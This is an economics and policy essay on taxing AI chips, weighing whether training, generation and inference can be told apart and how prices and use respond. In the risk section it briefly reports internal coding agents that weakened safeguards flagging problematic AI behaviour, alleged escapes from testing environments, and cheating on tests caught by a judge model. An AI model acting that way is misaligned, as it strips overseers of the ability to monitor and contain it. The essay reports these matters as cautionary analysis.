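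There is a good argument for counting generation as training, since the run could not happen without it, but the tax office would then have to know what the output was for, because generation for training uses nearly the same software as ordinary inference. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning system whose generating chips ran standard serving software with an added command for loading new weights. Reflection also ran a separate judge model to catch attempts that cheated on the tests. The judge's weights never changed, so even a rule that covered every model being trained would leave it out.

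### Training material written by models

Developers also use inference to generate training material before a run begins. *Olmo 3* describes a set of about 2.25 million examples for teaching its larger model to reason. Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1 generated much of the reasoning in them. For some programming problems, QwQ-32B generated up to 16 answers each, and the developers kept those that passed tests generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

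Denain and Wu count synthetic data as research and development, which makes sense when a developer produces it for itself. It is harder to classify when another company runs the model. For OpenAI, writing those tests was an ordinary sale. The 13 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic accuses MiniMax of collecting were also ordinary sales for Anthropic. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, an invented figure, they came to 26 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Beam's pretraining text. A tax office could misclassify all of them and lose almost no revenue, even though the material may have helped a competitor a great deal.

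Training a model on another model's output is called distillation. Reflection used a version of it to combine two specialised models, one trained for reasoning and agent work and the other for conversation and safety. The new model generated an answer, and one or both of the specialised models, acting as teachers, calculated the probability they would have given each token. The new model's weights were then adjusted to bring its probabilities closer to theirs. With a single teacher of the same size, the count is again 2 operations per weight for generating the answer, 2 for processing it with the teacher, and 6 for updating the new model, which is the only step that changes any weights.

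Sometimes nobody knows at the time that inference will contribute to training. The set for Olmo's larger model includes about 76,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The inference behind those conversations served users at the time, and part of the record later became training material. A tax charged by the chip-hour would require classifying the work before anyone could have known about its later use.

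### What large training runs need from hardware

A government could avoid judging what each chip is used for by taxing only chips that suit training. Large training runs have special hardware needs, starting with fast links between chips. In pretraining, thousands of chips each process part of the text and must combine their results before any can start the next step, so one slow link or chip delays the whole run. Inference can be split among groups of chips that work independently. In the Instella run, the two generating systems used eight chips each, and neither had to wait for the other. But a large model still needs fast links within each group, because it does not fit on a single chip.

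Training also needs more memory. A common method keeps about 16 bytes for each weight: the weight itself, the calculated change, a more precise copy and two running averages that smooth the updates. For a model the size of Beam, that is 8 terabytes, or about 100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, before counting any working data. For inference, the finished weights take 1 terabyte at 16 bits each, or 13 such chips, and a quarter of a terabyte at 4 bits each, or 4 chips.

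Numerical precision is a less reliable way to tell training from inference. Training involves many tiny adjustments that low-precision numbers would round away, while a finished model can often run on them. Reflection made 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Beam without further training. But developers have also learned to train at lower precision. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax trained its M2 model in an 8-bit format, so a tax that treated 8-bit arithmetic as a sign of inference would have missed that training run.

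### The H20

American export controls have already tested whether a chip's specifications can separate training from inference. Early rules limited chips' arithmetic speed and the speed of the links between them. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links. Somala argues that Chinese companies stockpiled H800s before the United States restricted them too, in October 2023, and used them to keep up frontier development, so the slower links did not prevent training.

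Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has much less processing power but more memory. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington research group IFP, calls processing power the main determinant of training performance and links memory bandwidth to inference. On that view, the H20 should be poor at training and good at inference.

This is because a chip generating text must read the model's weights from memory for every new token, but can use one reading to answer several requests. A 16-bit weight takes up 2 bytes and requires 2 operations per token, so the chip does one operation per byte read for each simultaneous request. With few requests, the arithmetic units are mostly idle while the chip reads from memory. The table shows how many simultaneous requests it takes before arithmetic becomes the limit, ignoring the memory that each conversation needs. The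 last row assumes a tax proportional to arithmetic speed, set at $8,000 for an H100.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second, 16-bit | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 TB per second | 4.0 TB per second |
| Requests before arithmetic is the limit | 291 | 37 |
| Tax in proportion to arithmetic speed | $8,000 | $1,200 |

When serving a few requests at once, the H20 should be about 18 per cent faster than the H100, close to the 20 per cent advantage Somala reports. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 simultaneous requests. Training is limited by arithmetic speed, so the H20 would take almost seven times as long as the H100. It can still train a model, since it performs the same operations.

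A tax on arithmetic speed would therefore fall more heavily on training than on inference, and a tax based on chip specifications may not be able to separate the two any better than this. Under the rates in the table, a company that served few users at a time could pay 85 per cent less tax per chip by using H20s, and its answers would be slightly faster. A busy service would pay about the same tax per token on either chip, because at full load the H20's lower tax and lower speed cancel out. The tax would fall less heavily on reinforcement learning than on other training. In a system like Beam's, chips similar to the H20 could do much of the generation at the low rate, and only the chips used for learning would need the arithmetic speed that is taxed at the full rate.

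The line would also move over time. According to Somala, GPUs' arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown about 1.6-fold. A fixed tax per unit of arithmetic would therefore charge new chips more and more for speed that text generation often cannot use. Software can have the opposite effect. DeepSeek found a method that cuts the memory needed for each conversation by more than 90 per cent, which lets a chip handle more conversations at once and makes arithmetic speed more important for inference.

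Export officials also found the H20 hard to classify as a training or inference chip. Somala wanted exports of it banned because inference had become a way to improve models, through reasoning, synthetic data and automated research. IFP reported that by October 2025 the United States required a licence for the chip and had approved limited sales, and Chinese regulators had told companies not to buy it.

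### Chips built for inference

Some makers sell chips for one use. Amazon designed Inferentia for running models and Trainium for training them, though it also promotes Trainium for inference. Groq designs its chips for inference alone. Nvidia's main data-centre GPUs and Google's recent TPUs handle both training and inference.

Whether an inference chip can also train models depends on its memory, its numerical precision and the software its maker provides. Training and inference use the same arithmetic, so a customs officer cannot identify an inference chip by an operation it lacks. Google's first TPU, which it began using in 2015, is one of the clearer examples of an inference-only chip. It worked with 8-bit whole numbers, which are too coarse for ordinary training, and Google used it only to run models.

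Exempting such chips would be easy to administer, because an officer could check the chip's model number. It would also be safer than exempting every chip that a buyer declares for inference, because the owner could not easily switch to training later. But a chip that cannot train a model may still be able to generate the attempts that another chip uses to train it. If inference chips took over generation in a system like Beam's, up to four-fifths of its chips could be exempt.

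### What an outsider can measure

An inspector could instead observe the chips while they work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of seventeen language models and twenty-five other workloads, including an idle chip. Their software first classified the chip's activity as AI work or not, then classified the AI work as training or inference. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models that were new to it.

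The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when the chip changes the weights after the backward pass. This step mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. Inference has no such step. The probe took 10 million readings a second, but accuracy hardly fell when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a different method, which needs no examples of training. Software learned what a chip's declared work looked like, in this case inference and idling, and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, and wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of those in which the model was generating text. The test again used only one chip, and the model was small, with 168 million weights. Kimpson found that the method depends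 on a complete record of permitted work. When the record left out idling, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. A business that started a new kind of inference could set off the alarm in the same way.

Both methods need a probe on each chip or on a sample of chips. An inspector could instead use the chip's own readings of its power, memory and activity. Kimpson cites an earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari that reached 98 per cent accuracy with such readings on nine types of GPU. But the readings come from the owner's software, so the inspector has to trust the owner.

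Metering a whole data centre's power supply would be cheaper. In large training runs, thousands of chips alternate in unison between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a cloud study in which these simultaneous peaks left only about 3 per cent of the power capacity spare, compared with 21 per cent for inference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter designed to detect this rhythm. It detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases without a large training run.

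At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute period, a site that only served customers would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Combining the evidence over a whole day solves most of this problem. Kimpson and colleagues found three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. A harder problem is that some inference has a rhythm like training, for example when a company works through a large batch of documents. These errors would not average out, so the same company could receive a wrong tax bill every month. The results also come from a simulated data centre, in which the main job used nine-tenths of the power for AI work.

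None of these experiments tested generation for reinforcement learning. The chips that generate attempts run no backward pass or optimiser update, so a probe would presumably classify them as inference. That label would accurately describe what the chips do, but a tax on training would then miss 82 per cent of Beam's system. The rhythm at the site's meter would probably also be weaker, because fewer than a fifth of the chips were training in step.

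### Network traffic, bills and developers' records

Network traffic could reveal more about what the chips are being used for. Beam's generating chips received new weights after every update, and a full set of weights takes up about a terabyte at 16 bits. A service for customers has little reason to replace its whole model that often, so repeated transfers of this size would suggest reinforcement learning, even on chips that only run inference. Kimpson and colleagues mention network monitoring and activity logs on the chips as possible evidence, but caution that both rely on hardware the operator controls. They give no accuracy figures for either method.

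Cloud bills are easier to obtain but reveal less. They show how many chips a customer rented, what type they were and for how long. A four-week rental of 10,000 connected chips would be a good reason to ask questions, but the bill would look the same whether the customer used them for reinforcement learning or to run a busy chatbot. Developers that own their chips don't have cloud bills for them.

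The developer's own records are the best available evidence for telling training apart from inference. The operation counts in *Divergent Paths* use exact numbers of generated tokens from the training logs, and Reflection recorded which version of Beam's weights produced each token. With records like these, a developer could report generation and learning separately, and an auditor could compare the totals with the number of chips and the hours they ran. Any exemption or rebate for generation would depend on such records. Although they can show that a batch of text was used in a training run, they cannot prove that text labelled as customer service was never used in one.

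## Whether running models adds to the risk

Two kinds of inference add to the risk from frontier AI. Extra inference on a hard problem can make an existing model more capable without further training, and AI agents inside the leading labs now help build the next models. A tax that exempted inference would cover neither. Most other inference, such as translating a letter or summarising a patient's record, has little to do with frontier risk.

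### How extra inference improves an answer

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, so if it has to answer a hard question immediately, it has only one forward pass to choose the first word. Test-time reasoning gives it more computation by having it write out intermediate steps first, sometimes over thousands of tokens. Each new token can build on the earlier ones, so the model can split a problem into parts, correct a mistake or try another method. OpenAI released the first prominent model of this kind, o1, in late 2024.

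A developer can also run the model on the same problem many times and keep the best attempt. Suppose a model writes a correct program on 2 per cent of its attempts, and a set of tests can recognise a correct one. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Using 100 times the inference has raised the success rate from 2 to 87 per cent with the same weights. Without the tests, the user would have 100 programs and no easy way to find a correct one. This is partly why extra inference helps most with tasks whose answers can be checked, such as some mathematics and programming, as Toby Ord of the University of Oxford points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025).

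Ord illustrates how large the gain can be with the board game Go. Using the same weights, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055 when it relied on its network's first suggestion. The best human players have ratings in the low 3,000s, and a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss.

### Trading training for inference

A developer that wants a certain amount of useful output can train a better model or run a weaker one for longer. Epoch AI illustrates this with two plans that deliver the same output from the same total computing. The table adds the tax on each plan at the earlier rates of 60 cents per chip-hour for a training-run tax and 33 cents for a chip tax. It again assumes that a chip completes 400 trillion useful operations a second.

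| | Train less, run more | Train more, run less |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 1 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Inference operations | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| Training-run tax | $42 million | $83 million |
| Chip tax | $69 million | $69 million |

The training-run tax charges the first plan half as much for the same output. This would give developers a reason to replace some training with inference, and taxed operations would fall by more than capability did. The chip tax charges both plans the same in this example, but in practice it would charge the first plan more, because chips usually complete fewer operations an hour when they generate text. Epoch AI adds that training and inference can replace each other only within a limited range, often a few factors of ten.

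Estimates of how much inference can replace training are rough. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes a rule of thumb that Villalobos and Atkinson published in 2023. They expected each technique they studied to cut training or inference compute about tenfold while increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold, and warned that the trade-off varied between techniques and subjects. Ord, citing the same study, equates ten times the inference with 3 to 10 times the pretraining. By that estimate, making up for a tenfold cut in training takes between 10 and about 125 times as much inference.

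A more recent paper, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), groups models by the computing used to train them and compares how many tokens the best in each group needed to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The best models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The paper gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but the token counts give about 14. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

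Even a factor of 14 may overstate the extra computing, because a model that took less training is usually smaller. If it has a third of the weights, each token takes a third of the arithmetic, so generating 14 times as many tokens requires less than 5 times as many operations. The models being compared also differ in more than their training computation.

Inference seems to be a good substitute for training on some tasks and a wasteful one on others. OpenAI released its open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one took nine times as much computing to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the smaller one gained more. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared ordinary models with models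 trained to imitate reasoning, whose answers were 7 to 15 times longer. The reasoning models came close to the best accuracy available for the computing they used on open-ended questions, but fell well short of it on most multiple-choice questions.

### Ord's argument and the replies

Thresholds like the one in the European Union's AI Act rely on a link between training computation and danger. Ord argues that inference weakens that link. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times the usual inference. In the first version of the argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord wrote that inference could "derail" governance based on training thresholds. By October, Ord wrote only that inference would complicate these thresholds, and that governments need not abandon them, because models with the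 most training also benefit from extra inference.

The same reasoning applies to a tax on training runs above a threshold. A developer could keep its runs below the threshold and make up some of the lost capability with untaxed inference.

Ord's most worrying case involves very little inference in total. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need answers to only a few questions, and could spend 100,000 times the normal amount on each. If an ordinary answer costs 1 cent, each of these would cost $1,000, and a chip tax that raised the price of computing by 13 per cent would add $130. Hardly anyone planning such an attack would be deterred by an extra $130 per answer, so a tax would do almost nothing to reduce this real danger from inference.

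Ord thinks reliance on inference could slow the widespread use of AI. If each task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks. The first AI systems to match human workers might then cost more than the workers, which would give governments and safety researchers time to study them. A tax on inference would lengthen that period slightly. But Ord also expects inference to spread across smaller data centres. These are harder for a government to monitor, though a chip tax would still apply to them.

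Ruiloba Portilla doubts that a 10²⁴ model could reach the level of a 10²⁷ one. More training led to higher scores at every level of inference, and in every period studied, extra tokens eventually stopped raising scores. But the measurements roughly support Ord's arithmetic. Each tenfold increase in training was worth 14 to 25 times the inference, so matching a thousandfold increase would require between about 3,000 and 16,000 times the inference, a range that includes Ord's 10,000. The disagreement is over whether a model can use that many tokens. On most of the tests, the number of tokens at which scores peaked had been rising, so the limit may keep rising.

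Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a later essay by Ord on the cost of inference, estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost. If costs keep falling at the estimated rate, a 13 per cent rise in the price of computing would delay the date at which a given capability became affordable by only three or four weeks. Epoch AI cautions that tests may exaggerate the trend, since small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on tests than in other work.

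Ord also considers what happens when developers feed inference back into training, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero. The program played 25,000 games against itself, using a search to improve each move. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, so that it played better without searching. It then repeated the cycle. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero could win by 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

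Ord is unsure whether the same loop would work for language models, where it could stall early or take years of engineering. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are in place, because the cost of running models through a standard set of tests has been falling about 73-fold a year, though with very wide uncertainty. Neither shows that any lab has got the loop working. If one did, outsiders might not know, because a developer could run every cycle in private. Ord notes that the AI Act's threshold would count the computing used in the loop, but the duties start only when the company puts the model on the European market. A training tax charged at the first sale would likewise not apply while the developer kept the model private.

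### AI agents doing AI research

Developers also use inference to run AI agents that write code, launch experiments and monitor training runs. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, according to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median was just over $600 in mid-August, according to the September edition (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day in October.

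OpenAI estimates that agents completed without help 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Success varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for spotting problems in training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models.

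People still supply most of the direction. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that staff credited humans with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about. But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

The best evidence that this work speeds up AI development comes from METR, an independent evaluator whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth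 in training computation did not cause it. If both estimates are right, the models would be improving at only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI assistance.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capability and safety work. A tax that depended on this division would need the kind of access METR did not get.

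An agent's work is ordinary inference, so a chip tax would cover it but a training-run tax would not. A token tax on sales would also miss it, because OpenAI does not sell the tokens its agents produce. If half of the median researcher's $2,400 a day paid for chips at $2.50 an hour, the agents would use 480 chip-hours a day, or 20 chips running around the clock, and the chip tax on that use would be about $158.

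At the median rate, 1,000 researchers use 20,000 chips, or about 1 per cent of the computing that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The true share is probably higher, because some researchers use far more than the median. But the agents may speed up research by much more than their share of the chips suggests, and a tax per chip-hour would not reflect that.

Exempting this use could also draw more chips into it. In August, OpenAI placed security restrictions on work with its Astra model. The following week, GPU use for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but use for other models rose, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. The restrictions were not a tax, and the chips stayed in training. But a lab that can redirect its chips within a week could also respond to a training tax by running more agents.

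### Why most inference carries less risk

A model must be trained before anyone can run it, so preventing one dangerous training run prevents every later use of that model, including use by thieves who copy the weights or by customers in countries without the tax. Ruiloba Portilla's results also indicate that inference cannot fully replace training. These are good reasons to tax training more heavily, but they do not show that all inference is harmless.

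Governments and developers also have better ways to prevent misuse than a chip tax. When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can refuse a request for help with a pathogen, look for suspicious patterns and close the account. A chip tax raises the cost of answering a question about a recipe as much as one about a pathogen. The developer's safeguards don't prevent misuse of open-weight models that people run on their own machines, but a small tax would be a poor substitute for them.

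Safeguards on customer use do little about agents inside a lab, where a model can cause trouble before any customer uses it. EconoTimes describes two internal coding agents at OpenAI that weakened the safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. It also reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents allegedly escaped their testing environments.

Customers mostly use inference for ordinary work, which is connected to frontier risk mainly because their payments help fund research. That connection is weaker than when an agent works directly on the next model. It also depends on the customer, because a rival developer could buy the same tokens for its own AI research.

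### Four classes of use

Inference includes activities with very different effects on other people. The table separates these activities from frontier research, using the earlier estimates of computing shares.

| Use | Share of AI computing | Costs to others | Benefits to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier research and development | 30%, including internal agents | More dangerous capabilities, pressure on rivals to race | Safety research, ideas that others can use |
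| Internal agents | Part of the 30% | Faster capability growth, agents that evade controls | Automated safety research |
| Customer use | 15% at the five labs, plus part of the other 55% | Misuse, job losses, misinformation | Medical and scientific advances |
| Other AI, such as recommender systems | The rest of the 55% | Loss of privacy, bias, harmful content | Better forecasts, less fraud |

Frontier research has the clearest link to catastrophic risk, but some of it makes models safer, as does some of the work done by internal agents. OpenAI hopes an automated researcher will also work on safety, and EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety work at the company rose by 77 per cent between January and September. OpenAI attributes that rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and a security incident in July, so it is weak evidence that using agents favours safety.

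OpenAI also admits that it does not know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

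The benefits of customer use go mainly to the customers. A hospital that uses AI to save doctors' time pays for the service and gets most of the gain. That gain doesn't justify a subsidy, but it is a reason not to tax the hospital for harm it doesn't cause. Job losses and misinformation do affect outsiders, but they depend on what customers do with the model's answers. Ord has also raised the concern that customer use will become less equal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Ord said that the era of everyone having access to the same AI was over, since OpenAI was introducing a tier at ten times the price. A tax passed on to customers would widen the gap in access.

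Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or advertisements people see. Critics blame them for spreading harmful content, but running them does not directly help anyone build a frontier model. At Google and Meta, the advertising income they bring in helps pay for frontier research, much as customers' payments do at other companies. Faivre and Cen warn that any tax may be a poor way to address harms to people's rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

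All four classes also add to electricity demand, and a uniform rate does suit that harm. Faivre and Cen cite an Ohio utility that told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Frontier risk, by contrast, comes mainly from the first two classes, and the second consists of inference. To tax only those two, a government would have to know who was using a chip and why, as well as whether the chip was being used for training.

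## What a chip tax costs users, and which use it reduces more

The use that bears most of a chip tax may not be the one that shrinks most. By the earlier estimates, frontier research and development would bear about 30 per cent of the tax. If a developer paid its share and trained exactly as before, it would lose money without making anyone safer. A small company that dropped an AI project because of the tax would lose the project without paying any tax. Judging the tax therefore requires separate calculations of who loses money and who uses fewer chips.

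How much a chip tax costs users and which use it reduces more both depend on how strongly people respond to price. Economists measure buyers' response by the price elasticity, the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1 per cent. A 10 per cent price rise cuts purchases by about 5 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by about 15 per cent at 1.5.

### From the chipmaker to the customer

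Economists call the share of a tax that reaches buyers as a higher price its pass-through. In a competitive market, and for a small tax,

pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity),

where the supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase output when the price they receive rises by 1 per cent. If chipmakers have a supply elasticity of 3 and buyers a demand elasticity of 1, buyers bear three-quarters of the tax. On the $40,000 chip from the earlier example, that is $6,000 of the $8,000.

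The answer changes when chips are scarce and factories already make all they can, because the supply elasticity is then close to zero. A chipmaker that already charges the most that buyers will pay can't add $8,000 without leaving some chips unsold, so it has to take the tax out of its profit. But a chipmaker may instead charge less than buyers would pay, to please long-term customers, and let them queue. It could then pass on the tax without losing a sale, and the cloud companies that buy the chips would earn less from each one.

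Nvidia's dominance also affects how much of the tax buyers bear. A monopolist with a constant cost per chip and a straight-line demand curve passes on half of a fixed tax per chip, because a larger price rise would lose too many sales. With other demand curves, it can pass on more. Nvidia's margins are high enough that it could absorb the tax and still profit from each chip, but it might not choose to. If only the United States taxed chips, sellers could send them to other countries, so American buyers would have to bear more of the tax than under a worldwide one to keep getting chips.

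Cloud companies that have spare chips and compete for customers would buy fewer chips until rents rose enough to cover the tax, as happens with other taxes on capital. In the earlier example, a 20 per cent tax passed on in full would raise the rent by 33 cents an hour, or 13 per cent. Akash Network, which runs a computing marketplace, also says higher hardware costs raise rental prices, but not one for one. Owners of older chips would collect the higher rent too, although they never paid the tax.

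A model developer starts paying the increase when it signs a new lease. Leading labs mostly rent chips under contracts of four to five years, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps labs find chips to rent. The rent on those chips stays the same unless the contract lets the cloud company pass on new taxes. This protection is limited because the labs add computing power so fast. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, so about three-quarters of what it had at the end of the year was added that year.

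Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much a chip tax would raise its prices. By the earlier figures, Anthropic spent at most about 18 per cent of its customers' payments on computing to serve them in the first half of 2026. If the tax made that computing 13 per cent more expensive and Anthropic passed on the increase dollar for dollar, prices would rise by about 2.4 per cent. If customers also covered the tax on research computing, the rise would be about 7 per cent. The rise could reach 13 per cent if Anthropic set its prices as a fixed multiple of the cost of serving customers.

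Research costs seem to affect prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, estimates that prices rise by 0.43 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in training cost, so tokens from a model that cost twice as much to train would sell for about 35 per cent more. This doesn't prove that developers pass training costs on to users, since models that cost more to train are often larger and cost more to run.

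Competition makes prices rise sooner for some customers than for others. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that, weighted by use, companies hosting open-weight models changed a price in 10.5 per cent of weeks, compared with 0.9 per cent for closed models, which only the developer and its partners may sell. Hosts of open models also have no large research budget to recover, so computing probably makes up more of their price. The cheapest models could therefore have the largest percentage price increases.

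A developer can also ration its service instead of raising prices. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Anthropic limited customers' use at peak hours when its servers could not keep up with demand. After a chip tax, a subscriber might pay the same monthly fee but reach the usage limit sooner.

### What the rise in rents shows

Chip rents rose in 2026 by more than a moderate chip tax would have added. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year contract for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. That 65-cent increase is about twice the tax in the example. Amazon raised the price of reserved H200 chips by about 15 per cent in January, according to Introl's *AWS Raises GPU Prices 15%*. The cloud provider Nebius announced that it would raise its rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 per cent from 1 October (Scott 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI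 Compute Prices By Up To 21%*).

The exact level of rents is harder to establish. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Both figures are well above the price a year earlier.

H100 rents rose because of demand rather than owners' costs, since most of the chips had already been running for some time. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had sold out. In a market this tight, clouds already charge what renters will pay, so a modest new tax would at first come mostly out of the profits of clouds and chipmakers. It would cost users little, but it would also barely reduce training.

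The effect on renters would grow as the tax discouraged new purchases, because fewer chips would be available to rent. Something similar happened early in 2026, when memory chips became much more expensive and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. Some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new data centres because the expected return had fallen. SemiAnalysis says this tightened the rental market further, but doesn't say how much capacity the market lost.

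The rise in rents is not evidence of how strongly use responds to price, because growing demand for chips raised both rents and use, whereas a tax raises the price without increasing demand. Measuring the response requires cases in which the price changed while demand otherwise stayed much the same.

### How customers respond

Most of the available evidence on tokens comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) describes an OpenRouter dataset that covers about 2 per cent of monthly AI use worldwide. OpenRouter's users are mostly software developers, who compare prices more than office workers using a company chatbot do.

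Demirer and colleagues give the most careful estimate of how token use responds to price. Expensive models are often better and attract customers for that reason, so they compared different companies hosting the same open model on the same day. They also controlled for speed and for lasting differences between hosts. A 1 per cent higher price was associated with 1.11 per cent fewer tokens. Without the controls for quality, the figure was 0.55 per cent.

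Even the better estimate doesn't measure the response to a tax. A customer who leaves one host for a cheaper one still uses as many tokens, and a tax on all chips would leave no untaxed host to switch to. OpenRouter's software also automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the response of the whole market is smaller than 1.11 in the short run. They expect a larger response over several years, since firms take time to decide how much AI to use.

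OpenAI's discounts last summer came closer to an experiment, because they made two of its models, Terra and Luna, cheaper on OpenRouter while a third, Sol, stayed at full price. The discounts ran from 27 July to 14 August and reached 60 per cent for Terra and 90 per cent for Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra, 13.8-fold for Luna and 1.1-fold for Sol. If use of Terra and Luna would otherwise have grown at the same rate as Sol's, these changes imply elasticities of about 1.8 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

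Some of this was switching too. Competitors' share of all tokens fell by 5.3 percentage points, and the share of OpenAI's other models fell by 1.9 points. But because shares add up to 100%, extra use of one model lowers the others' shares even if nobody switches. Most competitors' volumes rose slightly, so some of the extra use was probably new.

The end of the discounts may be more relevant to a tax. The price of both models doubled, yet daily use over the next six days averaged 38 per cent more than during the discounts. Only about a third of the customers stayed, but they were the large ones. Six days is too short to show much, and use may still have been growing for other reasons, but the increase suggests that companies don't quickly abandon a model they have built into their software.

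Estimates from long-run trends are much larger. Analysts at the consulting firm Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while use grew by 450 per cent (Fortune, 2026). If the lower price had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 2.5. But the analysts give other reasons for the growth, including better models and agents that use more tokens per request.

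Paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 44-fold between January and November 2026 as the average price fell by 83 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity dropped from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth. An elasticity of 1 means that lower prices leave spending unchanged, and in the latest four weeks customers bought 39 per cent more tokens while spending about the same. Kedrosky's *Chart of the Day* (2026) describes the elasticity as falling towards zero, but this confuses elasticity with the growth of spending.

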